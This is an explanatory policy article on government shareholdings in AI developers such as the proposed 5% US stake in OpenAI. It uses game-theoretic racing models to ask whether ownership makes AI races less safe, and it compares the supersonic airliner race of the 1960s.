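# State ownership of AI developers and the race between national champions

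## What it means for a government to own part of an AI developer

State ownership of an AI developer means that a government holds shares in a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence. This became a practical proposal in the United States in 2026. On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the federal government 5% of its equity. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March funding round, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the other leading American developers to give up the same share. The stock would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state corporation that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration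 5% stake, say reports*.

The administration that would receive the shares was then deciding which models the companies could release. At its request, OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of its newest model, GPT-5.6. Anthropic, a rival developer, had suspended access to its most advanced models after the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. The government lifted that order two days before the report appeared. Axios noted in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that a shareholding would give the government a "vested interest" in such decisions. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the same worry about federal shareholdings in general when he told CBS News that the referee now has a personal stake in the teams (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*).

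One worry is that a government that owns part of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time) might press it to go faster and shield it from safety rules and foreign competitors. But governments also treat firms in which they hold no shares this way. A national champion is a domestic firm, whoever owns it, that a government favours because it hopes the firm will secure the country's place in an industry. State ownership is hard to judge mostly because its effects are hard to separate from the effects of being a national champion.

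### Forms of ownership

Shares can carry votes at shareholders' meetings, a say in who sits on the board, a claim on dividends, and access to information about the company. A government can hold very different combinations of these rights.

| Form | Votes | Board seats | Dividends | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or majority ownership | Enough to decide ordinary votes | Most or all | Most or all | Whatever the state's directors ask for |
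| Minority stake | In proportion to the shares, or none if the shares are non-voting | Only by agreement, or with other shareholders' support | In proportion to the shares | What other shareholders receive, plus anything the contract adds |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Sometimes one | Little or nothing | Whatever the contract provides |
| Sovereign fund holding | As the size of the stake allows; the fund's managers cast them | As the size of the stake allows | Paid to the fund, which may pass them on | As for other shareholders |

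A firm in which the state holds a controlling share is a state-owned enterprise. The United States has created a few in emergencies. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, and it lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to Fortune (2025). It also held about 92% of the insurer AIG. It had sold all its shares in both companies within about five years.

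Most of the newer American deals give the government far less than control. In 2025 the government took a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a producer of rare-earth magnets, and a ten-year warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. A warrant gives no vote until the holder uses it, but its value rises with the share price.

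A government's control over a company therefore need not match its financial interest in it. A golden share lets a government block a sale or a factory closure but earns it almost nothing. With a non-voting stake or a warrant, the government profits if the company grows but has no formal say in how it grows. The 5% stake in OpenAI's offer is closer to the second kind, because a holder of 5% cannot outvote the other shareholders. Formal rights understate a government's influence, though. The federal government also writes rules, grants export licences and buys software, so a company has reason to listen to it whether or not the government has a vote.

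It also matters who holds the shares on the state's behalf. In June 2026 two members of Trump's cabinet favoured different designs, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use AI equity to seed Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the administration set up for American children. The gains would then go to families, and any political pressure to protect the share price would come from voters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, which would make the government itself the investor. Such a fund can operate well away from daily politics. Singapore's Temasek, for example, looks for commercially attractive investments, publishes audited accounts and hands part of the proceeds to the government.

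### Who owns what in late 2026

There is no public sign that the federal government has agreed to take a stake in any American frontier developer since July. Altman had pitched the idea to the administration as early as the beginning of 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump called it "a beautiful thing". Mueller reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had turned away from the idea, and The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* cited an unnamed source who said that no such talks had taken place with Anthropic. On 28 September, just after Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs, an interviewer asked him why the government did not take shares in them as it had in the chipmaker Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he answered, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. After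 the November midterm elections, CBS News discussed Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, as a possible next purchase and named no AI lab among the government's holdings.

One obstacle is that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios, whereas the government paid for its Intel shares with money Congress had already set aside for chipmakers. Price is another obstacle if the government has to buy its stake. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics, so the 5% stake discussed in July would now be worth more than $60 billion.

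The administration has taken stakes in many companies outside AI development. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a count carried by Mint, found 43 deals involving stock or warrants since January 2025, with a total cost of around $30 billion. Fourteen are in semiconductors and at least 16 are in metals, critical minerals and other natural resources. The list also includes nine quantum-computing firms, though most of those deals have yet to close. The Cato Institute counts companies instead of deals and finds 41. Some of the agreements rest on legal authority that no court has tested, and no single office manages all the deals.

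Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go much further than OpenAI. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The threshold is $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies that cross the threshold later would owe the tax within 90 days. Firms with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

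A commission of seven would manage the AI sovereign wealth fund proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No party could hold more than four seats, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. The commission would have a mandate to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The mandate does not include maximising the value of the shares, but a fall in share prices would shrink the payments to the public, because the fund would pay out 5% of its market value every year. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that these payments would start at more than $1,000 for each person in the country. The bill would also bar the use of the fund's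 money to bail out AI companies.

When Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The midterms have since given the Democrats control from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump would still have to sign it. He said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, but the stakes he was discussing were voluntary.

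Anthropic leans towards taxes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay in June that the government could finance a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the tax on capital gains, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company has also suggested a "digital dividend", a payment to Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. But for a future of unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing alongside new tax revenue. A tax would bring the government money without giving it a vote, any other say in how the companies are run, or a reason to protect their share price, although the Treasury would still collect more when AI companies did well.

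European governments have put money into domestic AI companies. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, holds a minority stake in Mistral AI, the Paris company that trains France's best-known language models. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to support British AI firms. These sums are small by American standards. The British unit's entire budget is less than a tenth of the $11 billion OpenAI received in November as the first instalment of a single funding round.

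Gulf states have bought stakes in American AI labs. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Humain's stake was due to convert into SpaceX shares. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has taken part in funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November round. Some foreign states therefore own parts of American frontier developers, while the American government, as far as anyone has reported, owns none. The Saudi and Emirati governments benefit financially when an American lab grows, but they do not regulate it in its home country, and its success is not a national achievement for them. In China, by contrast, state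 investors back domestic developers, including DeepSeek.

### The case for a public stake

Supporters of public ownership mostly argue from fairness and control, and few talk about speed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders compares AI with Norway's oil. He argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because developers trained their models on millions of people's books, songs, code and conversations, largely without asking or paying them. He also wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, and when he introduced the bill he spoke of an ability to slow the technology down.

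The economic argument for a public stake starts with the unequal ownership of capital. The richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the poorer half own about 2.5%, according to figures cited by the economist and writer Sebastian Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode. If AI raises the return on capital and lowers the demand for labour, that gap widens, and a public shareholding moves some of the gains to people who own no stock. The LPE Project, a forum for writing on law and political economy, adds that a tax paid in stock both raises revenue and gives the government influence over corporate governance. On the same episode, Jonathan Hillman of the Council argued more narrowly that taxpayers who support a firm through grants or loans bear the losses if it fails, and that equity gives them part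 of the gain if it succeeds. The government earned a good profit from the warrants it received when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler around 1980.

How much money a small stake would bring is less certain. Mallaby calculated that 5% of the twelve largest American AI companies, defined broadly enough to include Apple, would give each citizen under 18 a one-time payment of just under $20,000. That would help someone starting out in life, but it would not make up for a ruined career. Alaska's fund took six years to make its first payment. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time, because they spend what they earn. A government that wanted cash would have to sell shares, and would then have a reason to care about their price. These doubts are about the financial return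 and don't affect the argument about democratic control.

### From shares to a race

The argument that state ownership feeds an AI race has three steps. Owning shares gives the state a financial interest in the firm and ties the state's prestige to the firm's success. This leads the state to fund the firm, push it to move faster, and protect it from regulators and foreign competitors. Rival states then do the same for their own firms, and the states begin racing, meaning that each gives up safety, money or caution to reach a capability before the other.

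Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculated that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and concluded that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. That incentive may not shape policy, because the officials who decide whether a model is safe to release do not personally receive the gain, and the $60 billion exists only on paper until the government sells its stake.

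So far, the evidence from AI labs that state ownership leads to favourable treatment consists of opinions about motive. Mallaby reads OpenAI's offer as a signal to investors that the government will support the company and steer contracts to it, which would make a loss-making firm easier to float on the stock market. Fortune (2026) likewise called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Hillman calls the offer closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. If these readings are right, OpenAI expects the government to favour a company it partly owns. That expectation could be wrong, and no lab has yet exchanged a stake for such treatment.

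The third step has the weakest support. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects other governments to demand similar stakes in exchange for access to their markets, and foreign customers to ask how neutral an American supplier can be. Those governments would be responding in kind, but competing for shares is different from racing to build more capable models with less care.

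Even if all three steps occurred in sequence, ownership might have caused none of them. In the September interview, Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation, saying that it could put companies out of business. His government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. If he had accepted the 5% stake in July, the same remark would have looked like a shareholder protecting an investment. The effect to measure is the ownership effect, which is whatever a government does for a firm that it would not do if it owned no shares in it.

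The second half of that definition has to be judged by comparison, because nobody can observe the same firm at the same moment with and without a state shareholder. An ordinary private company is a poor comparison because governments choose what they buy. Hillman finds that most of the recent American deals went to fields with some strategic importance. Officials would have been generous to those fields anyway, so any difference in treatment between a state-backed chipmaker and a private furniture company will mostly reflect the importance of chips. A better comparison is a private champion, a firm that the government considers just as important but does not own. Comparing a firm's treatment before and after the state buys in can also help, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

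American AI developers in 2026 are privately owned national champions, and the government's treatment of them has been mixed. The administration resisted regulating them, but it also held back GPT-5.6 and cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. If the federal government later took a stake, its treatment of them would have to become more or less favorable before anyone could attribute an effect to its ownership.

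## How revenue and prestige change a government's interest in speed

A government gains from a successful AI lab even if it owns none of it, because it taxes the lab's profits. Shares add to a financial interest that the government already has. One simple way to write that interest is as a payoff with four terms:

payoff = tax revenue + value of the state's shares + prestige from winning − expected harm

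Moving faster raises revenue, share value and prestige if it brings in customers or puts the country ahead of a rival. If it leaves less time for testing, it also raises expected harm, which is the probability of an accident or serious misuse multiplied by the damage it would do. A government that weighs only these effects will want more speed until the added expected harm outweighs the added gains.

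Buying shares directly changes the equity term and may also change the prestige term, but it does not change the damage an AI accident would do to the public.

### Comparing the stake with the tax

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion. If the government delayed a model for safety reasons and this cut the company's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose $6.25 billion. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter commentary (scenarica, 2026), bases its case against public stakes on such losses and describes each safety delay as partly "a markdown of a public asset".

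The same delay would cost the government money even if it owned no shares. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit. If investors will pay $1,250 billion for that 79%, the government's 21% is worth about $332 billion (0.21/0.79 × 1,250). A 10% fall in profits would cost it $33 billion in future taxes. A 5% stake would therefore raise the government's financial exposure to OpenAI's profits by about 19%. A 50% stake, the size Senator Sanders has proposed, would raise it by about 188%.

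These figures assume that OpenAI pays the full rate on all its profits, that the United States taxes all of them, and that the government values future money as investors do. AI labs will probably pay less, because American companies can deduct research costs and the shares they give employees, and can carry past losses forward to reduce later tax bills. Profits earned abroad may also face a lower American rate. A government stake matters more relative to tax revenue when a lab pays less tax.

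| Tax rate actually paid | Value of the tax claim | Added by a 5% stake | Added by a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | $332 billion | 19% | 188% |
| 10% | $139 billion | 45% | 450% |
| 5% | $66 billion | 95% | 950% |

At an effective tax rate of 5%, a 5% stake would almost double the government's exposure. But the table leaves out taxes on the lab's employees, on investors who sell their shares at a profit, and on other businesses that earn more by using AI. Including them would make the stake look smaller by comparison.

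The calculation also assumes that the government cares only about its own revenue. A government that valued every dollar its citizens earned equally would already count the gains of private American shareholders, so moving 5% of the shares from them to the Treasury would not change its interest in speed. Acquiring shares that would otherwise belong to foreigners would increase that interest, because the country gains when the state holds them instead. OpenAI has Emirati and Japanese investors, so there would be some effect of this kind.

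### Visible shares and invisible taxes

Politicians may not weigh an equity stake and a tax claim by their size. A share price moves as soon as investors change their expectations, while the tax arrives years later, mixed with the Treasury's other revenue. Officials can take credit for a rising stake, as they have with the government's shares in Intel. Between OpenAI's funding rounds in March and November 2026, a 5% stake would have gained about $20 billion on paper. On the assumptions above, the government's tax claim grew by about $106 billion in the same months, but no public account records that gain.

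A profits tax and an ownership stake also reward different behaviour. A lab that spends everything it earns on larger models pays no profits tax, yet its shares may rise quickly. In a commentary, scenarica writes that "A state that taxes you wants you to earn", whereas a state that owns part of a company wants it to grow. For a president who serves four years, the tax on a loss-making lab is worth almost nothing, while the stake is worth tens of billions of dollars.

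A public fund would also employ someone to manage its shares. In scenarica's account, a fund manager who sat in on a discussion about delaying a model would have a duty to point out what the delay would cost, and over many decisions that pressure would make the discussions less cautious. This argument applies well to a fund that must maximise its returns, but less well to Sanders's commission, which has a wider mandate.

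The share price might not matter much. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing, Nairametrics reported, so its value becomes public only when it raises money or someone leaks the terms of a deal. A paper loss of $6.25 billion is also small for the federal government, about 0.1% of its yearly revenue.

The delay of GPT-5.6 in June offers a little evidence of how revenue affects a government's interest in speed. The administration asked for the delay even though taxes, at the full rate, entitled it to more than five times as much of OpenAI's future profits as a 5% stake would have. Officials either judged that reducing the risk was worth the lost revenue or never thought about the revenue. If they never thought about it, the delay reveals little about how they would treat shares, which are much harder to overlook.

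### A stake in the precipice model

The payoff formula leaves out the rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

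A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

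s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.8, each team chooses a safety level of 0.625, and the probability of disaster is 37.5%.

State ownership enters the model mainly through enmity. Suppose the teams are two states, and each values winning at 100, a rival's win at 20, and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 0.8, as before. If each state takes a stake in its own lab that adds 5 to the value of winning, enmity rises to about 0.81 and the probability of disaster to 38.2%. If the stakes add 50 instead, the probability rises to 42.3%. In this illustration, a stake changes the danger much only if it is large relative to everything else the state hopes to gain.

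Even this small effect depends on what the shares are worth after a defeat. A lab that comes second can still sell its products. If it kept a fifth of its value, the stake would add 5 to the state's payoff from winning and 1 to its payoff from losing, so enmity would stay at 0.8 and the danger would not change. A stake raises enmity only if the lab's value depends more on winning than the state's other interests do.

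Shares in a foreign lab have the opposite effect. If each state held a stake in the other's lab that added 5 to the value of a rival's win, enmity would fall to 0.75 and the probability of disaster to 33.3%. The Emirati and Saudi investments in American labs are one-sided stakes of this kind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same model to study developers promising to share very large profits, which would also give the losers something when a rival succeeds.

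In the model, the team that owns the lab also chooses its safety level. A government with 5% of OpenAI's shares does not choose the company's precautions, so its enmity affects them only through its rules, funding and pressure. Funding would change capability rather than enmity. When every team knows every other team's capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e). Funding therefore makes the race safer if it extends the leader's advantage and more dangerous if it helps the second team catch up.

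### What newer models add

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete for a military technology, and "decisiveness" is how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so both stay careful. When it is high, even a small rise in enmity can sharply reduce safety. A government stake would therefore do the most damage in a race where small leads settle the outcome.

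In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, enmity is high when states are already bitter rivals or when the technology would greatly increase the winner's power. Neither source depends on who owns the developer. The United States cut corners on the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one, and it would presumably have been more careful had Britain been the competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how much a state dislikes disasters, and suggest that democracies mind them more than autocracies do, but that a democracy facing a less careful autocracy will lower its own safety in response.

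If the prize for winning is large enough, a government's stake in a developer may make no difference. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who expect to lose enormously by coming second will race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is, and a few billion dollars in shares cannot make them race harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more optimistic about the leading country, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind it is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

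### Subsidising a champion against a foreign rival

A state that owns shares in a lab may also subsidize it, but a well-known economic explanation for such subsidies doesn't depend on ownership. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models an industry with so few firms that each earns more than a normal profit. Governments first announce their subsidies, then firms choose how much to spend on research, and finally how much to produce. A subsidy makes it credible that the home firm will invest heavily, so the foreign firm cuts back and some of its profit moves to the home country. Both governments have this incentive, and both countries end up worse off than if neither had subsidized its firm.

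In this theory, the government wants its country's firms to earn more abroad, whether they are public or private. Owning a stake would strengthen that motive only if the government cared more about its own accounts than about national income. The theory therefore predicts much of the behaviour that critics of state ownership worry about, even when the champions are private.

Eaton and Grossman's *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* finds that a subsidy often helps the home country when firms compete by choosing quantities, but that a tax is generally better when they compete by setting prices. A foreign rival will often produce less when the home firm expands, which benefits the home firm. But the rival will usually respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, and both firms lose profit. A tax makes the home firm charge more, which gives the rival room to raise its price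 too.

AI labs compete on both quantity and price. They order chips and data centres years ahead, which resembles choosing a quantity, and then undercut each other on the price of using their models. The United States also has several labs competing for the same foreign customers. Eaton and Grossman find that when a country has more than one exporter, an export tax can be the better policy if each firm correctly anticipates how the others will react.

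Ideas about how to train models spread quickly between labs. Leahy and Neary show in *R&D Spillovers and the Case for Industrial Policy in an Open Economy* that when research helps other domestic firms, a tax on it may be better than a subsidy. So a government that wanted only national profit would not always pay its champion to go faster. A government that pays for speed when doing so doesn't raise national profit may have misjudged the market, or may want something other than profit.

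*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the risk of a catastrophe, which these trade models omit. In its model, developers buy compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) and divide it between performance and safety. A government or cloud provider can offer some developers a lower price. A small subsidy for one developer can make a catastrophe more likely, but a very large one makes it less likely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can afford to use its cheap compute for safety.

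Cheaper compute for everyone can increase or reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, it reduces safety when better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. If doubling compute improves performance and safety research by the same proportion, extra compute spread over both makes the system more dangerous when a 1% rise in performance undoes more than a 1% rise in safety.

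A state shareholder that backs a national champion could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how large a lead its money gives the company. AI becomes safer only if the lead is so large that no competitor can threaten it. A subsidy is unlikely to produce such a lead over a foreign lab that has its own government's support.

### Equal shares in every domestic lab

OpenAI's offer assumed that every leading American lab would give up the same 5%. An investor who owns part of only one lab gains when that lab takes customers from another, but an investor with equal shares in both does not. Economists usually worry that common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms, weakens competition and raises prices. Weaker competition could be useful, however, if labs are competing to release dangerous models sooner.

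In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs that compete for one commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. In the model, a racing lab accepts an extra month of delay only if it lowers accumulated hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points come from the wish to be paid sooner, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

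A common rule that maximised the three labs' combined payoff would accept the delay for just 0.25 points. One of the labs wins the prize whatever the common speed, so the group gains nothing by hurrying. In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. Gan does not discuss ownership, but an investor with equal shares in all three labs would want to maximise their combined payoff.

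The figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the speed he assumes. When he lowers the probability to 25%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and removing the contest accounts for 44% of the reduction instead of 65%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which he can remove the contest and the uncounted danger.

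OpenAI and Anthropic already share some owners, and they still compete hard. The technology writer M.G. Siegler estimates that Amazon holds about 20% of Anthropic and 6% of OpenAI, and that Microsoft holds about 23% of OpenAI and 1.3% of Anthropic, so each company still has a favourite. Financial investors hold much smaller stakes, which give them little ability to influence a company's direction, according to an analyst quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*.

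A government could influence AI labs through regulation instead of shareholder votes. The profits tax already gives the government a similar claim on every American lab, so it has no financial reason to favor one over another. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would give it one, because the government would gain five cents whenever a dollar of market value moved to OpenAI from a competitor. Equal stakes in every lab would avoid that distortion but wouldn't add much else.

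Sanders's fund would hold half the votes in every large lab, so it might be able to set a common pace for all of them. Using shares to slow only one lab would achieve much less. In Gan's main scenario, if one lab slows to the speed the common rule would set, the other two slow only part of the way, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common pace would also weaken competition, which ProMarket already describes as threatened by the interlocking investments between AI companies and their suppliers.

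An American government with equal stakes in every American lab would still lose money and influence if a foreign lab such as DeepSeek took their customers. Gan leaves foreign competitors out, but his results for different numbers of labs allow a comparison. It is a rough one, because three combined labs would have more compute than any single lab in the model. The probability of catastrophe is 81% with four labs and 53% with two. If three American labs acted as one against a single Chinese lab, the race would look more like the two-lab case. The risk would be lower, but still far above the 6% that a rule covering every lab achieves.

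### Prestige

Governments sometimes pay for achievements that earn little revenue, and prestige may explain why. The political scientist Lilach Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige* (2018) that states engage in conspicuous consumption, as rich people do when they buy things to display their wealth. An aircraft carrier or a space programme impresses other states partly because few of them can afford one. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon (2018) argue that the Apollo moon landings and the huge fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century were both attempts by a leading power to protect its standing.

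Prestige differs from revenue in two ways that matter for a race. First, if the expense is part of what impresses people, rising costs do not discourage a government as they would an ordinary investor. Second, much of the prestige goes to the first country to reach a milestone. Prestige therefore raises the value of winning but not of losing, which increases enmity in the precipice model.

The space race shows how strongly prestige can affect speed. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given speed low priority in the American satellite programme. After the launch he revived the delayed Vanguard project, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA. Governments ran both space programmes, however, so the episode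 cannot show whether they would have cared less about a race between private companies. Americans can take pride in OpenAI, and their politicians can claim it as a national success, without the state owning any of it.

A stake could add to this by letting the government claim the success as its own, but it would also make the government share the blame for a disaster. In the two-state example above, stakes that added 5 to the value of winning raised the probability of disaster from 37.5% to 38.2%. If each state also lost reputation when its own lab caused a disaster, a loss worth only about 0.7 on the same scale would bring the probability back to 37.5%. Fear of blame can therefore offset a much larger financial incentive, if officials expect a disaster to be traced to their lab. Prestige discourages caution when the likely failure is commercial, because a government that has tied its reputation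 to a project finds it embarrassing to cancel, as Britain and France found with Concorde.

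## The supersonic airliner race of Britain and France, the United States and the Soviet Union

In the 1960s, governments funded three supersonic airliners. Britain and France built Concorde together, the United States financed most of the work on the larger Boeing 2707, and the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144. None of the governments got its money back. The firms that designed the aircraft ranged from private to wholly state-owned, so the race provides a small test of whether governments push harder for firms they own.

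| | Concorde | Boeing 2707 | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe makers | Sud Aviation (French state) and British Aircraft Corporation (private until 1977) | Boeing (private) | Tupolev design bureau, under a Soviet ministry |
| Development money | British and French governments | US government (75%, later 90%) and private companies | Soviet government |
| First flight | March 1969 | None | December 1968 |
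| Passenger service | 1976–2003 | None | 1977–1978 |
| Aircraft built | 16 production aircraft and 4 earlier ones | None completed | 16 that flew |

### The treaty of 1962

In March 1959 a committee of British engineers and officials recommended building a supersonic airliner. It expected development to cost £75–95 million and airlines to buy between 150 and 500 aircraft. By November 1962, when the Cabinet had to decide, the estimated cost had risen to £150–170 million and likely sales had fallen below 170. The ministers who had examined the proposal told their colleagues that it was not justified on normal economic grounds, according to *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), which draws on Cabinet papers and the memories of people who worked on the project.

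The Cabinet approved it anyway. Sir Peter Baldwin, who worked in the Cabinet's secretariat, recalled the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settling the matter by saying "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". Ministers also hoped that a joint project would help Britain join the European Economic Community, but President de Gaulle vetoed the British application less than two months after the two countries signed the agreement.

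Britain and France signed their agreement on 29 November 1962. The seven articles of the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) split the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. They set no limit on costs and included no provision for either country to withdraw. As late as July, the draft had covered only further studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000.

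The treaty's lack of a break clause was deliberate. When an official asked about it, Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had negotiated most of the treaty, replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. A Foreign Office lawyer recalled a different explanation, that the French usually backed out. Aubrey Jones, who had first suggested the joint project to France in 1959, had wanted to restrain the British side, because he was tired of seeing the Treasury cancel aircraft and thought it would find a shared one harder to cancel.

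### How Concorde drew in the United States

On 4 June 1963 Pan American, a private American airline, announced that it was taking options on six Concordes, according to HistoryNet. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Pan American Decision to Take Option on Concorde Supersonic Transports* (1963) records part of a telephone call that day between President Kennedy and his Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, about how the news would affect an American programme. The next day Kennedy told graduating Air Force cadets that the United States would build its own supersonic airliner. Time's *Aviation* noted that this passage was not in the text of the speech issued the day before.

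In *Remarks at Colorado Springs to the Graduating Class*, Kennedy (1963) promised a supersonic airliner "superior to that being built in any other country of the world" and cited "competition from across the Atlantic" as one reason for building it. He also said "we shall not go further" if the early design work did not produce a safe aircraft with fares that travellers could afford and airlines could profit from.

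American officials disagreed about how quickly to develop a supersonic airliner. The Soviet threat to American prestige weighed heavily in the decision, according to the *Editorial Note* in the US State Department's official history. But the department's officials wanted a safe and commercially viable aircraft and saw no reason to shorten the schedule just to win the race. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, wanted to move faster and warned that without a supersonic airliner the country would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world".

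In December 1963 two outside advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, recommended going ahead with the programme but called it dangerous to tie its schedule to Concorde's. They expected a better aircraft to win most of the market even if it arrived two or three years later. In terms of the racing models, they thought a small lead would not decide the outcome. By the end of 1964 President Johnson was defending the programme's delays as time for careful development.

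Concorde therefore shows that a national champion can draw another government into a race. Nobody has yet shown that a state stake in an AI lab has this effect. The American government owned neither Boeing nor the airline Pan American. It joined the race because foreign governments were paying for a rival aircraft and Pan American wanted to buy it.

The Soviet Union had started design work in the late 1950s. Its Council of Ministers approved the Tu-144 in July 1963, a month after Kennedy's speech, and wanted the first aircraft ready in 1966. The prototype first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

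### Why Britain stayed in

Labour won the British election of October 1964 and wanted to cut what it called "prestige projects". Ten days after taking office, it announced that it wished to re-examine Concorde. It had not consulted France, or even its own aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, who then had to fly to Paris and explain. The French never openly threatened to sue in the international court at The Hague, but they never ruled it out. The British government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose such a case and might have to pay about £200 million.

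Eileen Denza, the Foreign Office lawyer who worked on that figure, explained that it was based on the losses a court would make Britain cover if it withdrew. If France finished the aircraft alone, it would have to pay Britain's half of the remaining cost as well as its own, and could then recover Britain's half as damages, so Britain would still pay half the bill while France got all the credit. The article *A Treaty too Far?* likewise says that Labour retreated after discovering that it had inherited a full international treaty and that leaving might cost more than continuing. In January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty.

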